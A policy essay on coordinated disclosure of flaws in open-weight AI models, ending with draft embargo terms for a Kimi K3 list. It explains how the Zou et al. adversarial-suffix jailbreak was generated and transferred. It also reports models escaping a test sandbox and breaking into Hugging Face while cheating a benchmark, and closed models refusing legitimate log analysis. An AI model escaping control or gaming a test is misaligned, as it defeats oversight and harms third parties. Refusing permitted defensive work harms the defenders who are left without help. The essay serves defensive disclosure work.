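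Automatic routing might even find that host for them. DeepInfra describes an aggregator, CometAPI, that sends a request to another provider if the first returns an error, which is useful during an outage. But if a host's new filter reports a blocked prompt as an error, the aggregator could pass the prompt to a host without the filter. Hosts should return a normal refusal instead, and aggregators should be on the embargo list even though they run no models.

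Competition gives hosts a reason to delay fixes. Most of the K3 providers in DeepInfra's comparison charge the same price as Moonshot, so they compete largely on speed and reliability. The fastest, Nebius, takes about 10 seconds to begin its answer, while Moonshot takes 55. Filtering every prompt and answer could slow a service down, and customers may leave if the filter blocks legitimate work.

Hosts might also distrust Moonshot's advice because Moonshot sells the same model. A warning to withdraw K3 for a week would look suspicious if Moonshot's own service stayed open. An independent tester could help by confirming the flaw.

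Rivalries between developers could also hinder coordination. To coordinate a fix for a jailbreak that works on both Claude and K3, Anthropic and Moonshot would have to share details before publication. US officials have accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable model to help build K3, though Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from copying. Even if both companies wanted to protect users, their lawyers might not let them exchange information about weaknesses.

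### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products, including software, to report security flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. If a Chinese developer takes part in an embargo, the Chinese government may therefore know about the flaw almost from the start.

The ministry has already penalised a company for not promptly telling the government about a flaw. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library. The ministry later suspended its information-sharing partnership with the division for six months. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares flaw reports with other bodies, including one connected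 to China's main civilian intelligence agency. This creates an opportunity for misuse, though it does not prove that the agency exploits any particular report.

It is unclear how far the rules cover AI models. A bug in the software that serves K3 would fit them easily. A jailbreak or a dangerous capability in the weights fits less naturally, and Moonshot would have to decide whether to report it. A cautious company might, given what happened to Alibaba.

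Telling the government about a jailbreak in K3 would add little danger, since a state with its own copy of the weights hardly needs a jailbreak. Disclosure would add more danger if the same prompt also works on closed models, or if the flaw is a backdoor that could be used against companies abroad. A tester who finds such a flaw might want to warn foreign hosts first so they have filters ready before Moonshot has to report anything. But Moonshot would then learn of the flaw later, and only it can repair the official weights.

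Researchers in China have less freedom to choose that order. Under the same rules, people who find and publish flaws must not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. It is also unclear whether a US company hosting K3 counts as its provider, and a Chinese researcher would take a risk by assuming it does.

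## Fixing the systems a model could attack before its weights are released

Hosted providers can block a dangerous capability for their own customers, but nobody can remove it from a local copy whose holder wants to keep it. If the capability is hacking, the owners of the software that attackers would target can instead repair that software before the weights are released, since much of it has a patch channel.

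### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to do this. Claude Mythos Preview could write working exploits by itself, and Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 400 of these, along with 1,600 lesser bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

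The figures for the open-source scans are better because Anthropic tracks them on a public dashboard. The table compares Anthropic's counts in May and November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

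The backlog tripled even though the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 new reports a week and patched about 23 flaws. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 flaws still unpatched in November, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

These figures are approximate. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed duplicates from the November total. The company also misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. But it counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

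Outsiders have had trouble checking the numbers. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has partly answered this with a public ledger that contains a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from its details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has altered them. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) counted published details for only 27 of 1,611 entries. When Garrity checked the records nearly five months into the project, the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard listed 421.

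### Why repair lagged behind discovery

Before anyone fixes a possible flaw, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces it, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 or so were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says many of the rest went unreported because of a lack of capacity. At least two companies know about these unreported flaws, but nobody is fixing them.

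Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Maintainers, who are already overloaded, then have to check the findings themselves. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, because a serious flaw took them two weeks to patch on average. Seven companies and AI labs, including Anthropic, have funded $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers cope, according to the Atlantic Council. Divided equally among the 680 projects on the November dashboard, that would be about $18,000 each, which does not pay for much of a programmer's time.

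Maintainers may also have good reasons to leave some flaws for later. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos Preview, one of which was a real vulnerability. The number of unpatched findings therefore somewhat overstates the danger.

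Flaws get fixed much faster when the people who find them own the code. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used its Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Some of those flaws may have been minor, but the customers did not have to persuade a volunteer to act. Mozilla's 271 fixes fit this pattern, as does Mosk's finding that firms in Glasswing kept up with their extra disclosures.

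### The lag as an unplanned embargo

The head start from Glasswing lasts until attackers can get a similar model without effective safeguards. An open-weight release gives all of them such a model at once. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore works like an embargo, during which defenders can use an ability that most attackers lack. UK AISI calls this lag "preparation time". But it has no agreed end date, and defenders can't ask for an extension if the patches are late.

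CAISI, a US government body, measured the lag between closed and open-weight models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and combined the results of several hacking tests into one score, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, so the lag was about four months.

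Mythos Preview was still well ahead, scoring 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, slightly less than it did in the later joint assessment of Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it did not refuse to develop an exploit in any of the ten tasks CAISI used to check this.

The lag depends on the task. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but on a long attack through a simulated network it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These two comparisons produced the estimate of four to seven months. The institute had measured six to ten months in 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's analysis, had estimated in May that the average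 lag in general AI abilities was four months.

GLM-5.3 may have ended Glasswing's head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. The weights were due about 20 weeks after Glasswing began, close to the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated as the best head start. But they assumed that patches would reach every machine within nine weeks. Around the time of GLM-5.3's release, the dashboard showed 421 patches for 26,153 possible flaws in open-source software, or under 2%.

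Researchers disagree about whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Barry's estimate, if it counts back from GLM-5.3's release, puts the model at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular also found a gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result for an open-weight model but behind the leading models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had recorded no completed attacks by the previous version. Defenders probably still had some time to prepare for the hardest attacks,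 but not for simpler ones.

Z.ai meant to use its two-week delay to strengthen the model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues still bypassed them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is plausible.

The delay might have achieved more if Z.ai had used it to help fix the software that GLM-5.3 could attack. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of at least medium severity. A developer could report such flaws and wait for the most important fixes before publishing the weights. Two weeks would rarely be enough. Z.ai's count averages about four of the more serious flaws per project, so a team that took two weeks to fix each one would need eight weeks.

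### What happens once attackers have the model

Defenders can keep finding and fixing flaws after the weights are released, but each fix becomes more dangerous to publish. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Mozilla's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive it in an update. The researchers gave the model only what an outsider could have known when each version came out, and asked it to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer.

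GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on setup and testing. They described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. Attempts on Chrome failed after similar spending.

To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. Mozilla patched that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Firefox therefore had a serious flaw even after Mozilla's 271 fixes in the spring, although this one may have entered the code later.

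Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to get them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours. This is a reason to finish repairing slow-updating software while the strongest models are still closed.

### Athena and early fixes for members

Glasswing's partners found flaws in other people's software too, and they needed a private way to share them. Chainguard, which later released the PHP fixes early, launched one called Athena on 15 June 2026. Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, a report for the industry group OpenUK, describes how it works:

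1. A member submits an unpublished flaw through an encrypted portal, and chooses who may see it and how long the embargo lasts.
2. Chainguard combines duplicate reports, works out when the flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version already has a fix.
3. Chainguard sends members repaired versions of the software before the flaw becomes public.

The first members included Cisco, Cloudflare, Docker and JPMorganChase. At launch, Chainguard reported more than 20,000 findings and over 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Three weeks later it had processed more than 40,000 findings. These are the company's own figures, and a patch in one of Chainguard's builds may not yet be in the project's official version.

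Like linux-distros, Athena shares flaws privately, but Chainguard also sells early fixes to its customers, which the rules of linux-distros would not allow. The sales help fund repairs, but they also give many more people access to the fix. Each repaired build contains clues to the flaw, and the PHP Foundation objected to Chainguard's early release in October for this reason. The risk is growing because AI models are getting better at reading compiled programs. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work back from Windows updates to the flaws they fix.

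Saini mainly objects that such schemes protect paying member organisations first, even though volunteers write much of the software and everyone relies on it. Project Lightwell, a rival service from IBM and Red Hat, initially restricted its top tier to financial firms. Saini accepts that publishing a fix may now help attackers sooner than defenders, so the schemes are not obviously wrong.

Whether outsiders lose depends on whether, and how soon, the flaw would have been fixed without the scheme. If Chainguard's customers pay for a repair that nobody else would have made, outsiders benefit as soon as the project adopts it. If the project's own maintainers would have fixed the flaw in a week, a month of early access for members leaves everyone else exposed for longer. Saini names two figures that would help to settle this: how long a fix takes to get from members to the public project, and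 what share of findings ever leads to a public fix. No vendor publishes either. Until they do, such a scheme should at least set a maximum embargo, as Openwall does, rather than let whoever submits the flaw choose the length.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays researchers to work with maintainers until the official project has a fix, rather than working through members. The programme led to the discovery of the PHP flaws, though Saini notes that it is small compared with the commercial services.

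### Why software suits this approach better than biology or fraud

Fixing systems before a model's release works only if defenders can list what needs fixing and someone can fix each item. Software meets both conditions fairly well. Each flaw is in a particular piece of code that a programmer can correct, and the corrected version protects everyone who installs it, whichever model an attacker uses. The list is never complete, as the Firefox tests showed, but each fix removes one way to attack. The approach works badly for software without active owners, such as the outdated firewalls that attackers broke into with PHP2Shell.

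Biology meets neither condition, because nobody can list all the ways a pathogen might harm people or send out a corrected version of the human body. Vaccines protect against particular diseases, and even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag. The nearest thing to a patch is probably having companies that make DNA to order refuse to supply dangerous sequences. That would make one step of an attack harder for every attacker, but people would still be vulnerable to the pathogen.

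An organisation can sometimes act against fraud, but fraud exploits the kind of social habit that Shevlane and Dafoe thought society could not easily patch. A Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Stopping that transfer did not make other customers harder to deceive. Banks can require extra checks on large payments, but these also slow down honest customers.

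In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about these harder cases. He expects AI to make bioterrorism slightly more effective before making it vastly more effective, so he thinks a small attack would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. The main weakness of this argument, which he acknowledges, is that such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning. A ban after the first attack would also not remove copies of the attackers' model from people's machines. For biology, it is therefore more important to keep the capability out of the weights before release.

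### The case that open weights help defenders

When a closed developer gives chosen organisations a head start, everyone else has to wait, including small firms and most volunteers. An open-weight model may be the first strong tool they can use without anyone's permission. Until one is released, better-connected organisations are safer than they are.

In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because the material looked dangerous. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies GLM-5.2 as one that helped. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that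 stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risks, calls this overstated.

The incident is good evidence that defenders need models they control. Closed developers can relax their safeguards for approved security staff, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but a victim may not have approval when an attack starts and may not want to send its logs to another company. However, GLM-5.2 was already months behind the best closed models, so its usefulness to Hugging Face does not show that defenders would have been better off if the weights of Mythos Preview had been public in April.

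Nvidia has organised an alliance of companies that wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Axios points out that both sides' positions match their commercial interests, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models and Anthropic earns its money by selling access to closed ones.

Price is another advantage of open-weight models. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. At such prices, a small project could afford to scan its code regularly. Attackers benefit from the low prices too, and they need only one flaw that the owner has missed. More scanning also does little for maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle, unless the same models help them check reports and write patches.

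Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further in early autumn and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had been public in April. He thought their release would have sped up an existing rise in attacks. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without an obvious disaster. PHP2Shell and several other critical flaws then became public, in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his argument but admitted he was nervous, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the industry handles software.

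Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the web page. But two months is a short trial, and it began 20 weeks after defenders got Mythos Preview. A release in April would have given attackers the same ability when maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws it could find.

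## What existing schemes for reporting AI flaws offer open-weight models

Glasswing reported flaws in ordinary software, which normally had a maintainer to notify. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model may have to warn its developer, a dozen hosts and the developers of other models with the same weakness. Since 2024, several groups have proposed schemes for reporting AI flaws, mostly with closed models in mind. A 2023 jailbreak shows what such a scheme would have to handle.

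### A jailbreak that carried over from open models to closed ones

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found a way to produce jailbreaks automatically. Their program added a suffix of odd-looking text to a forbidden request to try to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. At each step, it used the model's weights to estimate which changes to the suffix might help, tested a batch of them and kept the best. It did this for 25 requests and several models at once so that the suffix would work widely.

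The method needs access to a model's weights, so the suffixes were developed on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and then tested on closed models with 388 harmful requests.

| Closed model | Request alone | With the best of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

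Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5. If so, knowing which models were trained on which others' outputs would help a finder decide which developers to warn.

Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before releasing their paper and code. They expected the examples in the paper to stop working, but did not know how anyone could fix the underlying weakness. They defended full publication by arguing that the method was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would eventually find it. They also thought their jailbreaks would add little harm for the time being, because many handmade ones were already circulating.

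The warning gave the closed-model companies time to block particular suffixes, but this was of limited use once the code was public, because anyone with a copy of Vicuna could make new ones. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 that same month and could not block even particular suffixes in downloaded copies.

The paper does not mention warning the developers of the other open models it tested, such as Falcon and ChatGLM, although the attack worked nearly every time on several open models. Those developers had no lasting fix to prepare, but a warning could have given companies running public chatbots on their models time to add a filter.

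### Deciding what counts as a flaw

One working exploit is usually enough to prove that software has a security flaw. But a language model may give a harmful answer once and then refuse the same prompt several times. PaLM-2's answers varied this way, so Zou and colleagues collected eight answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. A stricter rule would have given a lower success rate for the same model.

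*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. Under this definition, an easy method for getting spam past a filter would be a flaw, but a single spam email that gets through is not, because everyone expects a filter to miss some.

This makes the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, very important. Cattell and colleagues accept that a developer can rule out many reports by stating that a model has no protections. They partly address this by counting widespread uses as intended ones, even if the card omits them. But the developer of an open-weight model may not know what those uses are. Kimi K3's card has no safety section, so someone reporting a flaw would have little to compare the model's behaviour with.

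*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the scheme at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports about OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers rejected most of the reports at first, usually because a participant had shown a single example of a known problem. They then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and claim $50 for each, so the organisers had stopped paying for single jailbreaks by the end of the first day.

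When a participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, the organisers changed the model card to rule out that use. A change like this is quick to make and may be enough for a careful company that is still choosing a model. It doesn't help someone who downloaded OLMo earlier and never looks at the card again.

The trial also showed how hard it can be to tell which part of a system is at fault. OLMo ran with a separate filter, WildGuard. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system re-prompted OLMo with an instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and the organisers noticed it only while processing reports. Each host of an open-weight model builds its own version of this setup, so a jailbreak prompt that works at one host may fail at another.

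Random variation also makes fixes harder to check. Suppose a jailbreak still works 1% of the time after a host installs a filter. If the host tries the jailbreak 100 times, there is a 37% chance that every attempt will fail and the host will wrongly conclude that the flaw is gone. The host would need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

### Giving a flaw a name

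Two companies discussing a software flaw can use its CVE number to confirm they mean the same one. There is no agreed equivalent of the CVE number for model flaws. Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE entries for flaws in machine-learning models and proposed a parallel catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures.

Flaw reports are easier to check for open-weight models than for closed services. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a closed service often cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw once the company has fixed it. A weight file stays the same, and a hash calculated from it identifies the exact version, so anyone with the file can check a report years later. Altered copies are harder to match to a report because they have different hashes but may have inherited the flaw.

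### Whom the schemes would tell

In Cattell and colleagues' scheme, the reporter tells the developer about a flaw and can appeal to an independent panel if the developer rejects the report. This suits a closed model, because its developer can fix the flaw. The hosts of an open-weight model would not hear about the flaw unless the developer passed the report on.

The proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) handles this better. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta explain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that a coordination centre would label each report and send it to organisations that subscribe to the label. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency to flaws that affect cybersecurity. A host could subscribe to every model it runs, and a company to the model its product is built on. If anyone could subscribe, attackers would too,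 so the centre would need to vet subscribers who receive reports during an embargo and open the label to everyone afterwards.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, lets the reporter choose who receives a flaw report. The reporter fills in one form with up to 30 questions, six of them required, and the system suggests recipients. The system can send the report to dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases, or the reporter can download it and send it privately. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, which is sensible because a store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

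Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including Meta, Hugging Face and Nvidia, on the design of their reporting scheme. No Chinese developer was among them, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Someone who finds a flaw in Kimi K3 needs a way to report it to Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes it.

Some developers offer no proper route for reporting jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

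Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports of jailbreaks, judge their severity and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Such a clearinghouse would have suited Zou and colleagues' attack, which affected several companies' models. To suit open-weight models, it would also have to notify whoever hosts them.

### Who decides the date

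Cattell and colleagues set no deadline of their own, but they give the example of researchers who told OpenAI about a way to extract ChatGPT's training data and published 90 days later. FLARE-AI asks reporters whether they plan to publish and roughly when, for example within 30 days. This information helps recipients decide what to work on first, but only two of the 12 existing schemes that Longpre and colleagues compared asked for it. Recipients haven't necessarily agreed to the reporter's plan, so if a reporter sends a flaw to six companies, somebody still has to settle on one date.

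The clearinghouse would do this by setting an embargo that allows a "reasonable time to fix" the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose it partly as an alternative to the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require in their reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without permission, even after they are fixed, and it is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks related to hacking is better because it requires no such agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies.

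Developers have less control over researchers with local copies of a model, who can test it without an account. Moonshot could ask these researchers to keep a flaw secret, but could do little to enforce the request. An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model therefore depends on terms that the researchers who find it consider fair.

### What happens to copies that nobody can update

None of the four proposals has a good answer for open-weight models. Cattell and colleagues mention open weights in a footnote, as the source of many later products, but their process ends with the developer. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through further training. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, which may be true of a hosted service but doesn't help with a model that has already been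 downloaded.

Labelled reports come closest, because a person running K3 at home could subscribe to its public label and receive a warning when the embargo ended. That would reach willing users who knew about the label. The proposals can do little about unwilling users, and it would be unfair to judge the proposals on that.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws bear on these flaws, but neither creates an embargo system for model weights.

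The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties. K3's licence probably would not qualify, because it requires large hosts to have a separate agreement. The exemption also does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

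Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, but Meta refused to sign it. Signatories agree to make an initial report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten days of a death. They also agree to make safeguards robust against attacks such as further training, taking account of how they release the model.

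These duties cover harm that has already happened, so a developer who learns of an unused jailbreak in its open-weight model does not have to report it as an incident. Neither the act nor the code requires the developer to warn hosts privately. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the practice in ordinary software. As Cattell and colleagues note, it requires software makers to have a process for coordinated disclosure. That duty and a duty to provide security updates apply from December 2027. The duty to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting applies earlier, from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller report within 72 hours. The national authority that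 receives the report can delay passing it on if the flaw is under embargo.

It is doubtful whether this law covers weights published on their own. It defines software as computer code, and a weight file is mostly a list of numbers. It also largely excludes open-source software supplied outside a business. The law more clearly covers a company that sells a product containing an open-weight model. From December 2027, such a company will have to report any flaw it finds in a component to the component's maintainer. Developers could then receive reports they would otherwise never get, though the company might not regard a jailbreak as a flaw in the legal sense.

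FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators such as the AI Office, so a developer legally required to report to them would still have to do so separately.

### Do private lists favour large companies?

Members of a private list learn about flaws before everyone else, and large companies are the most likely members. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their system may favour organisations that have the resources to process its machine-readable reports. A large host could also use early knowledge to win business, for example by telling customers that its K3 service was safer than a small rival's before the rival had heard of the flaw.

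The best reply is to choose members by what they can do with a warning. That would admit a five-person host that can install a filter overnight and exclude a large company that takes a month. The linux-distros list works roughly this way. The coordinator could also supply a finished filter so that small hosts don't have to write their own.

Individuals with local copies would still hear about a flaw last, because admitting all of them to the embargoed group would amount to publication. This puts them at a disadvantage, and the only fair compensation is to keep the embargo short.

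### Does secrecy conflict with open research?

People often publish weights because they want outsiders to study them. Secrecy could keep useful research from defenders, who could, for example, use the method Zou and colleagues published to generate attacks and train models to resist them. Secrecy can also protect a developer's reputation, which is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint about the existing confidentiality agreements.

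But openness may protect models less than it protects software. Zingg and colleagues argue that even when a developer publishes the training data as well as the weights, there is too much data for people to inspect thoroughly, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Researchers can also publish most of their work while withholding the dangerous details. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, publishes its method, scoring rules and edited prompts, but shares the complete transcripts only with affected companies and, in confidence, with the paper's reviewers. A hash of the private material can later prove that everyone received the same version.

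Other researchers can't fully check results based on prompts they can't see, so the secrecy should be temporary where possible. Permanent secrecy is easier to justify for a model's answers about building a weapon than for the prompt that produced them.

### Draft terms for a Kimi K3 list

No developer has published terms for a list of this kind. The following draft is for Kimi K3, with time limits that are suggestions.

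1. **Coordinator.** An independent body runs the list and judges how serious each flaw is. Moonshot is a member but does not control the list, because it competes with the hosts. If someone finds a backdoor, the coordinator may warn the hosts before Moonshot. Zingg and colleagues note that it is hard to prove whether a developer planted a backdoor or collected data that somebody else had poisoned.

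2. **Members.** Any organisation may join if it runs K3 for other people, maintains a program for serving it, routes requests between hosts or stores its files. It must show that it can act on a warning within three days. There is no minimum revenue or fee. Companies that only resell another host's service do not need to join.

3. **Flaws covered.** The list accepts backdoors and unsafe behaviour in ordinary use. It accepts a jailbreak only if it gets past most members' current defences or also works on a well-protected closed model, since attackers already have plenty of ordinary ones. It accepts a dangerous capability only if hosts could realistically block its use.

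4. **Reports.** The reporter gives the hash of the weight file, the host or serving program, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes. The reporter also lists any other models that have the flaw, so that the coordinator can contact their developers. Nobody may send illegal images to the list, even as evidence.

5. **Confidentiality.** Members share a report only with staff who need it to prepare a fix. They may not mention it in marketing or give selected customers early protection. A member that must report flaws to a government has to explain this when it joins. The coordinator can then decide when to tell that member.

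6. **Length of the embargo.** The embargo lasts at most 14 days from when the coordinator confirms the flaw. It does not wait for corrected weights, which could take months. For a backdoor, the coordinator announces after 14 days that the model is unsafe to rely on, but keeps the trigger secret until Moonshot has replaced the weights. Holders of local copies can then stop using the model for sensitive work without learning how to attack other people's copies.

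7. **Testing.** The coordinator tests each host's fix at least 300 times, using reworded versions of the prompt that the host has not seen. It also sends harmless requests on the same subject, because a filter that blocks those will drive customers to another host.

8. **Ending early.** Members switch on their fixes at the same time. The coordinator alone may bring the date forward, if the details leak or an attack succeeds against real users. Failed attempts are not enough, which should avoid a repeat of the argument between Chainguard and the PHP team. A member that goes ahead on its own loses access to future reports.

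9. **Notice to everyone else.** When the fixes go live, Moonshot posts a warning on K3's download page and emails everyone who has signed up for security notices. The warning explains what to do if no new weights are available, such as installing an updated chat template or avoiding a certain use. Hosts tell customers who have trained their own versions to test them. If corrected weights exist, Hugging Face stops offering the old ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from such sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

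10. **Publication.** The reporter may publish the method and results on the agreed date, with credit from the coordinator. The reporter withholds prompts that still work for up to another 90 days, and then decides whether to release them. Moonshot cannot extend this period because some local copies still have the flaw, since some of them always will.
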